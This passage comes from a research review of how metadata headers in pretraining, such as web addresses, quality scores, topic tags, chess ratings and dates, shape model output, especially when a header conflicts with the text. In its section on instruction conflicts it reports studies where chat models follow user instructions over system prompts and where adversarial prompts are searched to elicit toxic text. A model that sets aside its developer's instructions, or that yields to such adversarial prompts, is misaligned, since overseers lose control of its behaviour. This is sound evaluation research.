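The difference in length may reconcile the two results, since the gap between the grammar models had also mostly closed by 100 tokens, and real words probably reveal more about their source than artificial symbols do. But header training never gave the probes an advantage in the grammar study, so length can't be the full explanation. The disagreement matters for conflicts because a model has to recognise a forum post as one before it can discount a Wikipedia header. The Sydney post is only 23 words long. If header training weakens recognition in texts that short, the model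 could follow the header because it hasn't detected the conflict.

### Which headers are worth having?

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of header in otherwise identical training runs. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and read 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The header was filled in for 90% of documents and empty for the other 10%, and the two were mixed evenly throughout training. The quality-score header gave a whole number, and the topic header gave one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article". At test time, the header was empty and each question followed five worked examples (five-shot).

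| Header in training | Five-shot average, nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.8% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Topic and format | 46.7% |
| Address and coarse quality score | 46.1% |
| Address, topic and format | 46.7% |
| All of these | 46.0% |

Only the address on its own helped. With it, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. But the advantage shrank to 0.2 points when the researchers removed the worked examples from the prompt. They see this as support for Higuchi and colleagues, because a longer prompt gives a header-trained model more information about what kind of document it is reading. The result is reasonable support but not a clean test, since worked examples also show a model how to answer.

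The same study failed to replicate MeCo. With headers for the first 90% of training and none for the last 10%, the model averaged 46.7%, the same as with ordinary training. Fan and colleagues mention differences in data, model and scoring software as possible reasons. Their learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, also peaked at a tenth of the value Gao and colleagues used for most models. The study still supports using headers in general, because the evenly mixed version saved 40% of the data, more than MeCo had, but it didn't replicate the benefit of saving the header-free documents for the end.

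*Beyond URLs* followed up on the negative results for quality and topic and found that the labels had been too coarse. The single-digit quality score made no difference, but a two-digit score raised the average to 47.3%. Free-form topic labels from a language model also reached 47.3%, while the fixed list of topics and formats stayed at 46.7%.

Castillo and colleagues provide a formula that may explain part of this. Let C be the text so far, Y the text to come and F the extra signal. If H stands for average uncertainty, the most that the signal can reduce the loss is

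I(Y; F | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | C, F)

Pretraining with accurate headers teaches a model to rely on the information a header adds about the coming text, beyond what the context already contains. A three-level quality score adds little, because a few sentences usually show how well a page is written. An exact web address adds more. Any header that describes the whole document should also tend to add less as the document goes on and the text reveals the same facts.

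The formula covers only the loss, though, and benchmark results did not follow the loss closely. In *Beyond URLs*, full URLs were the only header that visibly made the loss fall faster during training, but fine-grained quality scores and topics also improved benchmark results. Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall to copying, since the last part of a URL often summarises the page and the model can take words from it when predicting the text.

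### Attention gathers on "https://"

One way to look for reliance is to see where the model attends. A transformer uses attention to draw information from tokens earlier in the text. At each position, many parallel units called heads each spread a fixed total of attention over all earlier tokens. Fan and colleagues gave their address-trained model from *Beyond URLs* 100 documents with their addresses and measured how much attention each part of the address received.

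Much of the attention went to "https://", which is the same in nearly every address and carries no information about the page. The domain and the rest of the address received relatively little. Researchers have seen this pattern in other models and call it an attention sink. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so when no token is useful to the head, the weight can go to a token that always appears near the start.

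Fan and colleagues then trained models with only one part of the address as the header:

| Part of the address | Example | Five-shot average |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | https:// | 46.6% |
| Domain | en.wikipedia.org | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address | /wiki/Metadata | 46.9% |
| Full address | all three | 47.7% |

The part of the address that received the most attention did not help by itself. The domain and the rest of the address each helped, and the full address helped more than either. (Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between domains and full addresses, at 56.7% and 56.8%.) A large share of attention on a header is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on it. With a false header, the attention might go to "https://" while the model ignores the site's name, or a small amount of attention to the name might determine the answer. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter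 has to change the header and see whether the output changes.

### When two accurate headers interfere

In the five-shot results above, adding a coarse quality score to the address lowered the average from 47.8% to 46.1%, below the model with no headers. A second accurate header would not hurt an ideal predictor on average, because the predictor could ignore what it didn't need.

Fan and colleagues call these conflicting signals, though both headers accurately described the same page. They suggest that the model learns to group documents by their addresses, and that the quality score imposes a different grouping. The result is tentative because the combination was run only once and scored within 0.6 points of ordinary training.

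*Beyond URLs* repeated the experiment with the finer quality score, which helps on its own. When the score was combined with the address, the model learned faster at first but ended up about the same as without metadata. It did not seem to use either header consistently. Moving a coarse quality score to the end of the document did not help either. The combination did no better than the address alone, although each method works separately.

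Redundant metadata is harmless in at least one case. Mukherjee and colleagues found that adding a country and a continent to a news article's web address barely changed perplexity. About 35% of their addresses already end in a country code, such as ".uk", so the extra labels mostly repeat what the model can read there.

These findings make it risky to apply the ideal predictor's sum to a header with several fields. Suppose the Sydney post's header contained both "en.wikipedia.org" and a top quality score. The sum would give this header more weight than the address alone, at least if the two fields can be wrong independently. A trained model might give it less weight than the address alone.

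### Training a model to prefer the signal

In ordinary training with accurate headers, the header and the text before any given word come from the same document. They nearly always support the same predictions, so the model can predict well by following either, and its training doesn't teach it which to follow when they conflict. This is also true of the headers that helped most in these experiments.

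Castillo and colleagues deliberately break the agreement by dividing documents into segments of roughly 256 tokens and splicing them, which makes the earlier text less useful for predicting what comes next. For each segment, the model also gets a list of features that the coming text has or lacks, drawn from a vocabulary of 844 for their three-billion-parameter model. An automatic tool extracts these features from another model's activations on the segment, so they describe the text that the model is about to predict. A separate part of the network processes the features, and the text being written can't alter how that part represents them.

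This is quite different from a text header above a document, but it makes the choice between signal and text clearer. When a splice interrupts the text, the preceding words presumably suggest one continuation and the features another, and the features are right. Training on enough of these cases gives a model a reason to rely on the signal over the text, which it would not have if every header matched its document.

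## If the header names one source and the text sounds like another, what does the model write next?

None of the studies cited here ran the most direct experiment, which would put the openings of Wikipedia articles and forum posts under both en.wikipedia.org and a forum's address. A model pretrained with headers would continue each opening, and the researchers would count how often the continuation resembles each source. Researchers have instead put an offensive message board's address above quiz questions, a fashion tag above a sentence about Julius Caesar, and claims of authority above contradictory instructions. In the tests that used source headers, the model mostly followed the text where the text had already narrowed the options, and the header had more influence where the text left them open.

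### Quiz questions under a 4chan address

Gao and colleagues gave four multiple-choice tests, without worked examples (zero-shot), to their 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model, which they had trained with web addresses on all but the last tenth of its data. They ran each test with no header, with the header boards.4chan.org (an anonymous message board known for offensive posts), and with the header www.factmonster.com (a trivia site).

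| Header | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The 4chan header lowered the model's CommonsenseQA score by 1.1 points. That is hard to distinguish from noise, because scores on that benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.9 points across repeated runs of ordinary training. The drops of 2.9 and 2.1 points on the two science tests are more convincing, and all four scores fell. The trivia header had a larger effect on CommonsenseQA, raising the score by 6.2 points.

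An ideal predictor might show the same asymmetry. A neatly worded school question is unlikely to appear on 4chan, so the predictor would discount the header and answer almost as if it were absent. The same question is expected on a trivia site, so the header would keep its weight. A more mundane possibility is that the model learned little about 4chan. Its training data had passed a quality filter, and the name "4chan" doesn't indicate what the site is like, whereas "factmonster" contains the word "fact".

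Multiple-choice tests also miss most of what a header might do. They record which answer gets the highest score, so they can't show whether the model would have written abuse after the question if it had been generating text freely.

The site in the header doesn't have to exist. Gao and colleagues made up addresses to suit their ten benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a science test and www.socialskillsassessment.com for a test of social common sense. They didn't try alternatives. With five worked examples in the prompt, these addresses raised the header-trained model's average from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the average of a model trained without headers went from 55.7% to 55.8%.

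Some individual scores suggest that a model can learn to use an address without header training, although the averages suggest otherwise. On CommonsenseQA, the invented address added 1.4 points for the header-trained model and 1.3 for the ordinary one, and on ARC-Easy both models lost more than a point. This isn't very surprising, because ordinary web text is full of addresses. Gao and colleagues report the comparison between 4chan and the trivia site only for the header-trained model, so we don't know how much of that 7.3-point gap comes from header training.

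### A polite header and hostile text

In Gao and colleagues' toxicity test, no text conflicted with the header, so it was easier for the header to have an effect. The Wikipedia header made both the ordinary and the header-trained model write less toxic text. The effect was larger in the header-trained model, whose toxicity fell to a fraction of what the ordinary model produced without a header. If a rant like the Sydney post had followed the header, the effect might have disappeared within a sentence.

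*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) did test a conflict between tag and text, though the tag marked quality rather than source. The researchers trained a small model of 124 million parameters on text in which each sentence was tagged "good" or "bad" according to a classifier's toxicity score. When given only the good tag, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained without tags. The researchers then searched automatically for prompts that brought out toxic text, and the tagged model still produced less of it. Across their tests, tagging cut undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to defeat the tagging.

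So a tag can still influence what the model writes when the text pushes the other way. The test isn't quite a conflict of style, because a prompt can provoke abuse without being abusive. Tagging by sentence may also have trained the model to handle such conflicts. Whenever a civil sentence followed an insulting one in the training data, its good tag conflicted with the text just above it but correctly described the sentence that came next. A model trained with one accurate header per document gets much less practice at this.

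### Why was Caesar assassinated? A fashion blog's answer

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues put the tag "Topic: Fashion & Beauty, Format: Personal Blog" above the words "Julius Caesar was assassinated because", which few fashion blogs would contain. The model had been trained with topic and format tags, so it had learned what kind of text normally follows such a tag.

They also varied how strongly the tag applied, with a method called classifier-free guidance. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate token a score, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Guidance computes the scores twice, once with an empty header (s₀) and once with the tag (s_c), and then exaggerates the difference:

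s(x) = s₀(x) + γ · [s_c(x) − s₀(x)]

Here x is a candidate token and γ is the strength. At γ = 0 the tag has no effect, and at γ = 1 the model uses the tag as it would in any other prompt. Values above 1 amplify the tag's effect, and negative values push the text away from the tag.

In terms of log-odds between two candidate words, γ multiplies the header's contribution and leaves the text's alone:

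ln odds = ln odds without the tag + γ · (change in ln odds due to the tag)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "power" is 100 times as likely as "jewelry" without the tag and only 10 times as likely with it. The tag has changed the odds tenfold, but "power", the word that fits the text, is still more likely. With the same model at γ = 2, the tag changes the odds a hundredfold and the two words are equally likely. At γ = 4, "jewelry" is 100 times as likely as "power".

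Fan and colleagues' outputs follow this pattern:

| Strength γ | Why Caesar died | What the text turns to next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He was trying to become king | A muddled story in which he flees to Greece |
| 1 | His assassins feared for their power | Roman tunics, and a stricter dress code after his death |
| 2 | His taste in makeup | Makeup as sun protection and medicine |
| 4 | He wore too much jewelry | Napoleon, crowns and earrings |

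At strength 1 the cause is still political, so the text wins the clause that it had already begun. The tag gets its way one sentence later, when the subject drifts to clothes. At strength 2 the tag takes over the cause as well. (At −2, with the tag pushed away, Caesar had killed too many people and become too dangerous.)

The row for strength 1 is the most informative about the model itself. Fan and colleagues point out that guided scores no longer give a faithful probability distribution, because the formula has shifted them. The header's win at strength 2 is therefore a fact about the sampling method.

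The header also determined the topic of the outputs, but their style more or less followed the text. Although the tag specified a personal blog, none of the outputs is in the first person or reads like one. They discuss cosmetics in the flat tone of the prompt, which resembles a poor history textbook. Fan and colleagues noticed something similar in other examples, where changing the topic tag had an obvious effect and changing the format tag had a subtle one. The training data may partly explain this, since it consisted of educational pages, and the blogs among them may read more like textbooks than most blogs do.

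These results rest on one sample at each strength. The paper says the model "sometimes" produces answers like the makeup and jewelry ones, so another sample at strength 2 might well have been political. The prompt is also only a few words long, so its text can provide little evidence.

In a larger test, Fan and colleagues used headers that suited the text. They took 50 prompts about health and 50 about history and had GPT-4o rate the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. Adding a matching header at strength 1 changed the header-trained models' average ratings by at most 0.3 points. At strength 1.5, the ratings were 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than without a header. The prompt had presumably already shown what the text was about, so an accurate header added little until the formula amplified its effect. Even here, header training wasn't always necessary.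 On the history prompts, guidance with a top quality score raised an ordinary model's rating from 5.5 to 7.0, while the model trained on quality scores reached 6.5.

### Where the text leaves the choice open

The header influences the continuation much more when the opening text is neutral. Fan and colleagues had their model, which was trained with web addresses, continue "Paris is known for" under different sites, again with guidance. Under medicalxpress.com, a medical news site, the model wrote that the city was known for 150 years of medical excellence. Under nytimes.com, it wrote a numbered list describing Paris as big, beautiful, rich and old. Under reddit.com, it listed cuisine, fashion, nightlife and cinema, followed by a community of actors called "REDdit" who perform scenes from French films.

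The headers changed the subject and tone but didn't make the text reliable. The medical version credits Paris with discovering insulin and X-rays, which were actually discovered in Toronto and Würzburg, respectively. The version under the *New York Times* address calls Paris the largest city in Europe. A model this small makes mistakes under any header, but the examples show that a continuation can sound like the named source without being as accurate. A change in style therefore doesn't establish that the header wins in general.

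Headers in chat prompts can have a similar effect. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, gave five chat models 100 requests that had nothing to do with place, each paired with all 193 countries. They stated the user's country in a short profile above the request, in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), or in both, and counted the answers that mentioned the country. When the profile named Kiribati and the request was for a metaphor involving time, Qwen3-8B wrote that time is a tide in Kiribati.

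| Model | Both | System prompt only | Profile only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7% | 21.6% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1% | 3.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3% | 12.2% | 9.3% |

When no location was stated, every model mentioned the country at most 0.04% of the time. Stating the country twice didn't always raise the rate, since Claude mentioned it less often with both headers than with the profile alone. The repetition adds no new information, so an ideal predictor's rate would have stayed the same.

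When Col and Chan replaced the country in the profile with the word "Unknown", Llama's rate of geographic references was between 0.48% and 2.86%, up to 72 times the rate with no profile. Some answers referred to the placeholder as a real place, "the kingdom of Unknown". Llama apparently treated the presence of a location field as a sign that location was relevant.

The system prompt also told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged them to add local details. The 22.3% for Llama's profile is uncertain too, because the paper lists 1,714 such answers, which is only 8.9% of its reported total of 19,300. And the header described the reader rather than the source of a document. The study does show that a header's subject can appear in the text even when the request doesn't call for it. It doesn't show what would happen if the two conflicted, for example if the request were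 about Norway and the profile named Kiribati.

### Who is speaking, the label or the voice?

When a label names an author or speaker, the text provides stronger competing evidence, because a writer's style is present in every sentence. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues used probes that recognised *Guardian* journalists from the text alone, but they didn't test headers that named the wrong journalist. Researchers who studied role confusion in 2026 did compare the two signals, and in the models they probed, the style of a passage outweighed the tag identifying the speaker.

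Chat models also get labels, and developers intend text labeled as the system prompt to override the user's message when the two conflict. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Control Illusion* with pairs of instructions that no answer can satisfy together, such as a system prompt requiring at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. They also swapped the instructions' positions, so that each one appeared in the system prompt. The six models followed an instruction given alone 75 to 91% of the time, but when two conflicted, they obeyed the system prompt in only 10 to 46% of cases on average.

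Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to sources of different standing: a CEO and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. The table shows how often the models followed the instruction from the source with higher standing.

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
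|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

The paper concludes that social cues learned in pretraining control these models more strongly than the system and user roles do, but its results support a weaker claim. A model that ignored the labels completely could score anything up to 50%, because each instruction takes both positions and the model would follow the "higher" one in half of the cases where it follows exactly one. Qwen's 34.2% for the CEO could therefore come from a model that ignores the CEO label. Only the scores above 50% prove that the label had some effect, and they are all from GPT-4o-mini, apart from Claude's 53.2% for the majority.

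Qwen, however, evidently preferred the user's instruction, since a model that ignored roles and followed most instructions would score far higher than Qwen's 10.1% for the system prompt. The cause may be the user's role, or only that the user's message comes later and is next to the task. The models also date from 2024, and the test concerns which instruction to obey rather than which source a text comes from.

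Models followed a priority label more often when the prompt explained it. Geng and colleagues added guidance on priorities and marked the instructions it applied to. With the guidance in the user's message, obedience on the simple version of the task rose from 7–47% to 52–81%. The models could evidently use a priority label, but the role alone wasn't enough to make them do so.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, looked inside one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, using a larger set of similar prompts. Probes on the activations just before the answer predicted fairly well which instruction the model was about to follow, and the signal was already strong around the tenth layer. Zeng also estimated how much the model's attention to each instruction made the first word of the answer more or less likely. The two instructions had opposite effects in 26% of conflicts between system and user instructions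 and 16% of conflicts between a majority and a minority.

When they did diverge, the system prompt had the positive push in only 11% of cases, while the majority's instruction had it in 72%. By this measure, the conflict between roles showed up more often in Llama, but the model rarely resolved it in favour of the system prompt. The measure is narrow because it covers only the first token and leaves out most of the computation between the prompt and the answer.

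The comparison would be cleaner if the instructions stayed the same and only the framing before them changed. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (2026) describes such a design, with 400 prefixes that express authority, urgency, reciprocity and the like, each of which can go before the same pairs of instructions. A similar experiment could test source headers by placing hundreds of true and false addresses above the same opening paragraph.

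### Does a header fade as the text gets longer?

An ideal predictor would let a long enough text outweigh any header that is sometimes wrong. To test whether trained models do the same, researchers would have to measure how much a header changes the prediction of the next token after 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens of text that contradicts it. None of these studies reports this measurement. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues measured attention to the header by layer, but not by distance from the header.

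MeCo's inference results hint that a header's influence fades as the text gets longer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the trivia address added 6.2 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.0 on OpenBookQA. With five examples, the invented quiz addresses added only 1.4 and 0.4. But the two settings used different addresses, and worked examples already show that the text is a quiz, which is most of the information a quiz site's address could provide. The examples could therefore have made the header redundant without weakening its influence.

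In the Caesar text at strength 1, by contrast, the tag's influence grew with distance. It had no visible effect on the first clause but a clear one on the following sentences, probably because "was assassinated because" leaves few sensible options for the next few words, while a new sentence can be about almost anything. If this is typical, a header's influence depends more on how tightly the latest tokens constrain what follows than on how many tokens have gone by. A test that scores only the next few words would then understate the header's effect.

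Training also limits how far a header can be from the text it applies to. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues split long documents into sequences of 4,096 tokens and repeated the header at the top of each. Gao and colleagues used sequences of up to 8,192 tokens. Neither group's models had to use a header from further back than these lengths during training, so their behaviour in a much longer prompt would depend on how well they generalise.

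The only result that bears on placement comes from Korbak and colleagues, who found that tags worked substantially better before every sentence than once at the top of the document. This may be because a header's influence fades and repeating the tag restores it. But sentence-level tags are also more accurate, since a document-level tag marks a whole page as good or bad even when it contains some of both. Repeating the same document-level tag before every sentence would show whether repetition alone helps.

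## Can a header promising skill or a date outweigh text that shows otherwise?

A header such as "Quality Score: 5" above a web page, or a player's rating above a chess game, makes a claim about ability that the writing or the moves can refute. Most of the evidence comes from code and chess, where a computer can check the result. In both, weak text lowered the quality of the output. Researchers tested one instruction to counter this effect, and it helped only a little. No experiment covered here systematically tests what happens when a player's rating conflicts with the moves.

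A model may write poorly under a header that promises quality either because it infers from the text that the author is weak and continues as that author would, or because it can't do any better. If a model continued the Sydney post badly under "Quality Score: 5", the first explanation would be more likely, because even modest models can write calm prose about Australia. With a chess game or a research report, it is much harder to tell which explanation is right.

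### Buggy examples made Codex write worse code

The classic experiment, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021), used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Chen and colleagues took 158 short programming tasks, each with a written description and automatic tests. For 30 of them, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. One function should sort the letters of each word alphabetically, but a single wrong variable name makes it sort the letters of the whole sentence, once for every word.

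Codex attempted each new task after seeing three other tasks with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. It wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Some prompts included a comment before the new task with an instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped a little, but most of the problem remained.

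*Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code in absolute terms, but they fell further short of the best code they could write. The paper attributes this to unwanted imitation. In the training data, buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts such files well will predict bugs.

The comment was a weaker signal than a header could be. Codex had no training with quality labels, and a request for correct code doesn't indicate who wrote the file. The earlier code could contain bugs and the request would still make sense, so it hardly contradicts the examples. Chen and colleagues suggested a stronger approach, labeling the training code by quality and then giving the model the "high quality" label when it is used. This might work better than a comment, since Korbak and colleagues' sentence tags reduced toxic text even under hostile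 prompts.

Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a light intervention, such as a different prompt or a small amount of further training, brings the skill out. By that standard, Codex was capable of doing better, since correct examples were enough. They also considered whether buggy examples made Codex perform worse because the examples were unlike its training data. They thought this was a small factor, since public code is full of off-by-one errors and typos.

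### Bugs that a model can't write its way out of

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) tested models on two sets of tasks with a bug inside the very function they had to finish. With the bug, the share of tasks solved on the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1% on one set, and from 24.1–37.8% to 1.2–4.3% on the other.

These drops are weak evidence about inferred skill, because a correct completion now has to compensate for the bug, which is harder than writing the function normally. The researchers read through the best model's failures and found two common kinds. Often the model didn't react to the bug at all and wrote the usual completion. In other cases it changed its output but still couldn't get around the bug, and a header promising an expert author would not give it the skill to do so.

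A model can also repeat a bug it has memorized. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 completes code with the same mistake the code's developers had made and later fixed.

Comments above code are more like headers, and they can help even when they are wrong. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) placed comments above lines where developers had once made a one-statement mistake, and some of the comments described the buggy version. Even with these comments, Codex produced a lower ratio of bugs to correct fixes than with no comment, while weaker models tended to follow the misleading description. Perhaps commented code is better on average, so a comment suggests a careful author regardless of what it says.

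All these models are much weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes are out of date. The reason for imitation still applies to any model trained only to continue text, though later training as an assistant may counteract it.

### Does a stated rating change how a model plays chess?

Chess separates skill from knowledge more cleanly. Players have Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in their games. Game records in the usual text format often list the players' names and ratings before the moves, so a model that reads them gets real metadata that no one had to add.

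A model can still fail to use the rating. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the stated rating barely changed the quality of the model's moves, and the paper suggests that the model may have learned one average way of playing for all ratings. In contrast, *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) attached a text encoder to an existing chess network and trained the combination on human games with written descriptions, and the resulting model's play varies continuously with the rating in the prompt.

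*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a rating's effect. They used Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating but plays the best move at higher ones. For each position, they then changed only the rating.

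Probes could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from Maia-2's activations with an accuracy of about 96%, which hardly varied with the rating. So Maia-2 still represented the threats when it was predicting a beginner's move. To recover the better moves, Jiao and colleagues tried amplifying internal features linked to the relevant concept and, separately, retraining only the final layer, which turns activations into moves.

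| Rating given to Maia-2 | Best move found, unchanged | Features amplified | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

A final layer trained only on activations from the highest rating kept most of the improvement at low ratings, which makes it less likely that retraining taught the model something new rather than revealing an ability it already had. A low rating can therefore hide most of a model's ability.

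Maia-2 receives the current position but not the moves that led to it, so the rating is almost the only evidence of the player's skill and doesn't conflict with the content.

### What the moves reveal by themselves

Moves are noisy evidence of skill, so it should take a number of them to outweigh a rating header. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong player finds the best move 60% of the time and a weak one 30%. Each move by a weak player then gives, on average, about 0.18 nats of evidence that the player is weak rather than strong. At that rate, it would take about 25 moves to cancel a header that provides 4.6 nats, like the 99% reliable one in the Wikipedia example. But a single absurd move would also cancel it if weak players make that move a hundred times as often as strong ones.

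Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million online games written as plain move text, with no header or ratings. He expected skill to be hard to judge early in a game, so he probed the activations between turns 25 and 35. For the larger model, a probe could tell players rated below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same network before training. The model had learned to estimate skill because that helps predict the next move.

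Karvonen then had the models play a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. Some games began normally and others began with 20 random moves. He also computed a "skill vector", the average difference between activations in high-rated and low-rated games, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations. The table gives the larger model's win rate, with a draw counting as half a win.

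| Start of the game | Unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Luck alone doesn't explain why the win rate fell to 16.7%, since random moves can leave either side ahead and should pull the rate toward 50%. Karvonen attributes the drop to the model treating the random moves as weak play and continuing in the same way. His probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low skill. Adding the skill vector restored about half of the lost win rate. It added less than three percentage points in normal games, so it wasn't simply making the model better at chess.

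The other half of the loss could remain because the model really does play worse in strange positions, or because the vector only partly corrects the model's estimate. Adding a vector at every move is also a much stronger intervention than putting one line of text at the top.

### A grandmaster header above bad moves

In an informal test described in *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI text-completion model, game records with headers naming Garry Kasparov (rated 2900) against Magnus Carlsen (rated 2800). In one game, White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that moves the king on the second move. The model responded by playing the Bongcloud too, one of the worst replies available.

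The content seems to outweigh the header here, but the reply may be consistent with both. Carlini mentions that Carlsen has played this exchange against Hikaru Nakamura, so the reply suits the named player as well as the opening. This is also a single example, and Carlini didn't test other headers. He thought the stated ratings made little difference.

In his other, larger test, Carlini took several thousand puzzles from real games and used a program to construct a different history for each board, made of legal but absurd moves such as giving away a queen for nothing. The model solved about half as many puzzles after these histories as after the real ones. Carlini offers two explanations, which match the two ways a header can fail. The model may have inferred that the players were weak, or it may have failed to track the board through the odd moves.

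Karvonen's skill vector supports the first explanation, but it was found in a different and far smaller model. Acher reports in *Debunking the Chessboard* that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could play whole games of legal moves even after strange openings, which counts somewhat against the second. However, 16% of its ordinary games against Stockfish contained an illegal move, most often an attempt to declare the game over.

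In Acher's experiments, the header also listed a rating well above the model's actual strength. His standard header named Carlsen with a rating of 2885, but he estimated that the model played at about 1750. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2885 would lose only about one point in 690 against a player rated 1750. Lack of ability is a more likely explanation for this gap than conflicting text, because nothing in an ordinary game indicates that Carlsen is a club player, at least until the model's own mistakes accumulate.

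The training data may also have made ratings less informative. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI paper reporting that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data were all by players rated 1800 or higher. The quotation doesn't establish that OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same way, but if it did, that model was trained on few weak games under any header. A high rating would then add little information, and the training data would have included no examples of absurd moves under a high rating.

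A proper test would use a model that reads both the rating and the full list of moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes one, called Allie. It represents a rating k as a blend of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

In Allie, a rating of 1750 is an equal mix of the 500 and 3000 ratings. An experimenter could give Allie the first 10, 20 or 40 moves of a beginners' game with ratings from 500 to 3000, and measure how quickly the rating stops affecting the quality of the next move. A skill vector like Karvonen's could then show whether any remaining weak play came from Allie inferring that the players were weak or from being unable to play better.

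### "Quality Score: 5" above a well-written question

Quality headers for ordinary text have been tested only in an easy case. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan and colleagues trained a model with quality scores, then put "Quality Score: 5" above benchmark questions. The model's average over nine benchmarks rose from 46.6% to 47.0%.

Nearly all of that gain came from CommonsenseQA, which rose from 41.0% to 44.3%, while the gains and losses on the other eight benchmarks almost cancelled out. Even with the header, the model scored below the 45.1% that ordinary pretraining achieved on CommonsenseQA without one, so the header mostly recovered performance that the model had lost through training with quality scores.

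The test contains no conflict, because the questions are well formed and follow five worked examples. As with the trivia-site header, the text already looks like what the header describes. The score also measures how educational a page is, not how often its author is right. To create a conflict, an experimenter would need to use misspelled or wrong worked examples, then compare a score of 5 with a score of 3 above the same examples. A gain from the higher score would show that the header has an effect even when the text contradicts it.

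### False dates move search results a little

Dates differ from quality scores because a model can use them in two ways. It can prefer one passage over another because of its date, or write as if the stated year were the present.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Qwen. For each of 129 search queries, a model ranked 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then put a false publication date above every passage, going year by year from 1926 at the top of the list to 2025 at the bottom, and had the model rank the passages again.

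Every model moved newer-looking passages up. The average year of the top ten rose by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places. Fang and colleagues conclude that the bias is pervasive, but judging by the size of the shifts, the content clearly outweighed the dates. The average move was between 1.8 and 5.3 places. If the dates had decided everything, the list would have reversed, passages would have moved 50 places on average, and the top ten would have become 90 years newer.

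Even this small shift may not be entirely due to the dates. The oldest dates started at the top, so any reshuffling would make the top ten newer.

The dates mattered more when the passages were about equally good. In a second test, four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the passage each model had preferred 1980 and the other 2025, and the choice reversed in up to 25% of cases on average. Some close choices might flip after any change to the prompt, so a version with the dates swapped would help isolate the preference for newer text.

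### Writing as of a date

Writing as of a given date requires a model to treat the date as correct and work out what was true then, while ranking requires neither. Under Dhingra and colleagues' prefix "year: 2014", a model should place LeBron James at the Cavaliers. If the text below the prefix describes his first season with the Lakers, which he joined in 2018, the model could continue as of either year, and a question about who was US president would show which. None of the date studies cited here put text from one year under another year's header and measured the continuation.

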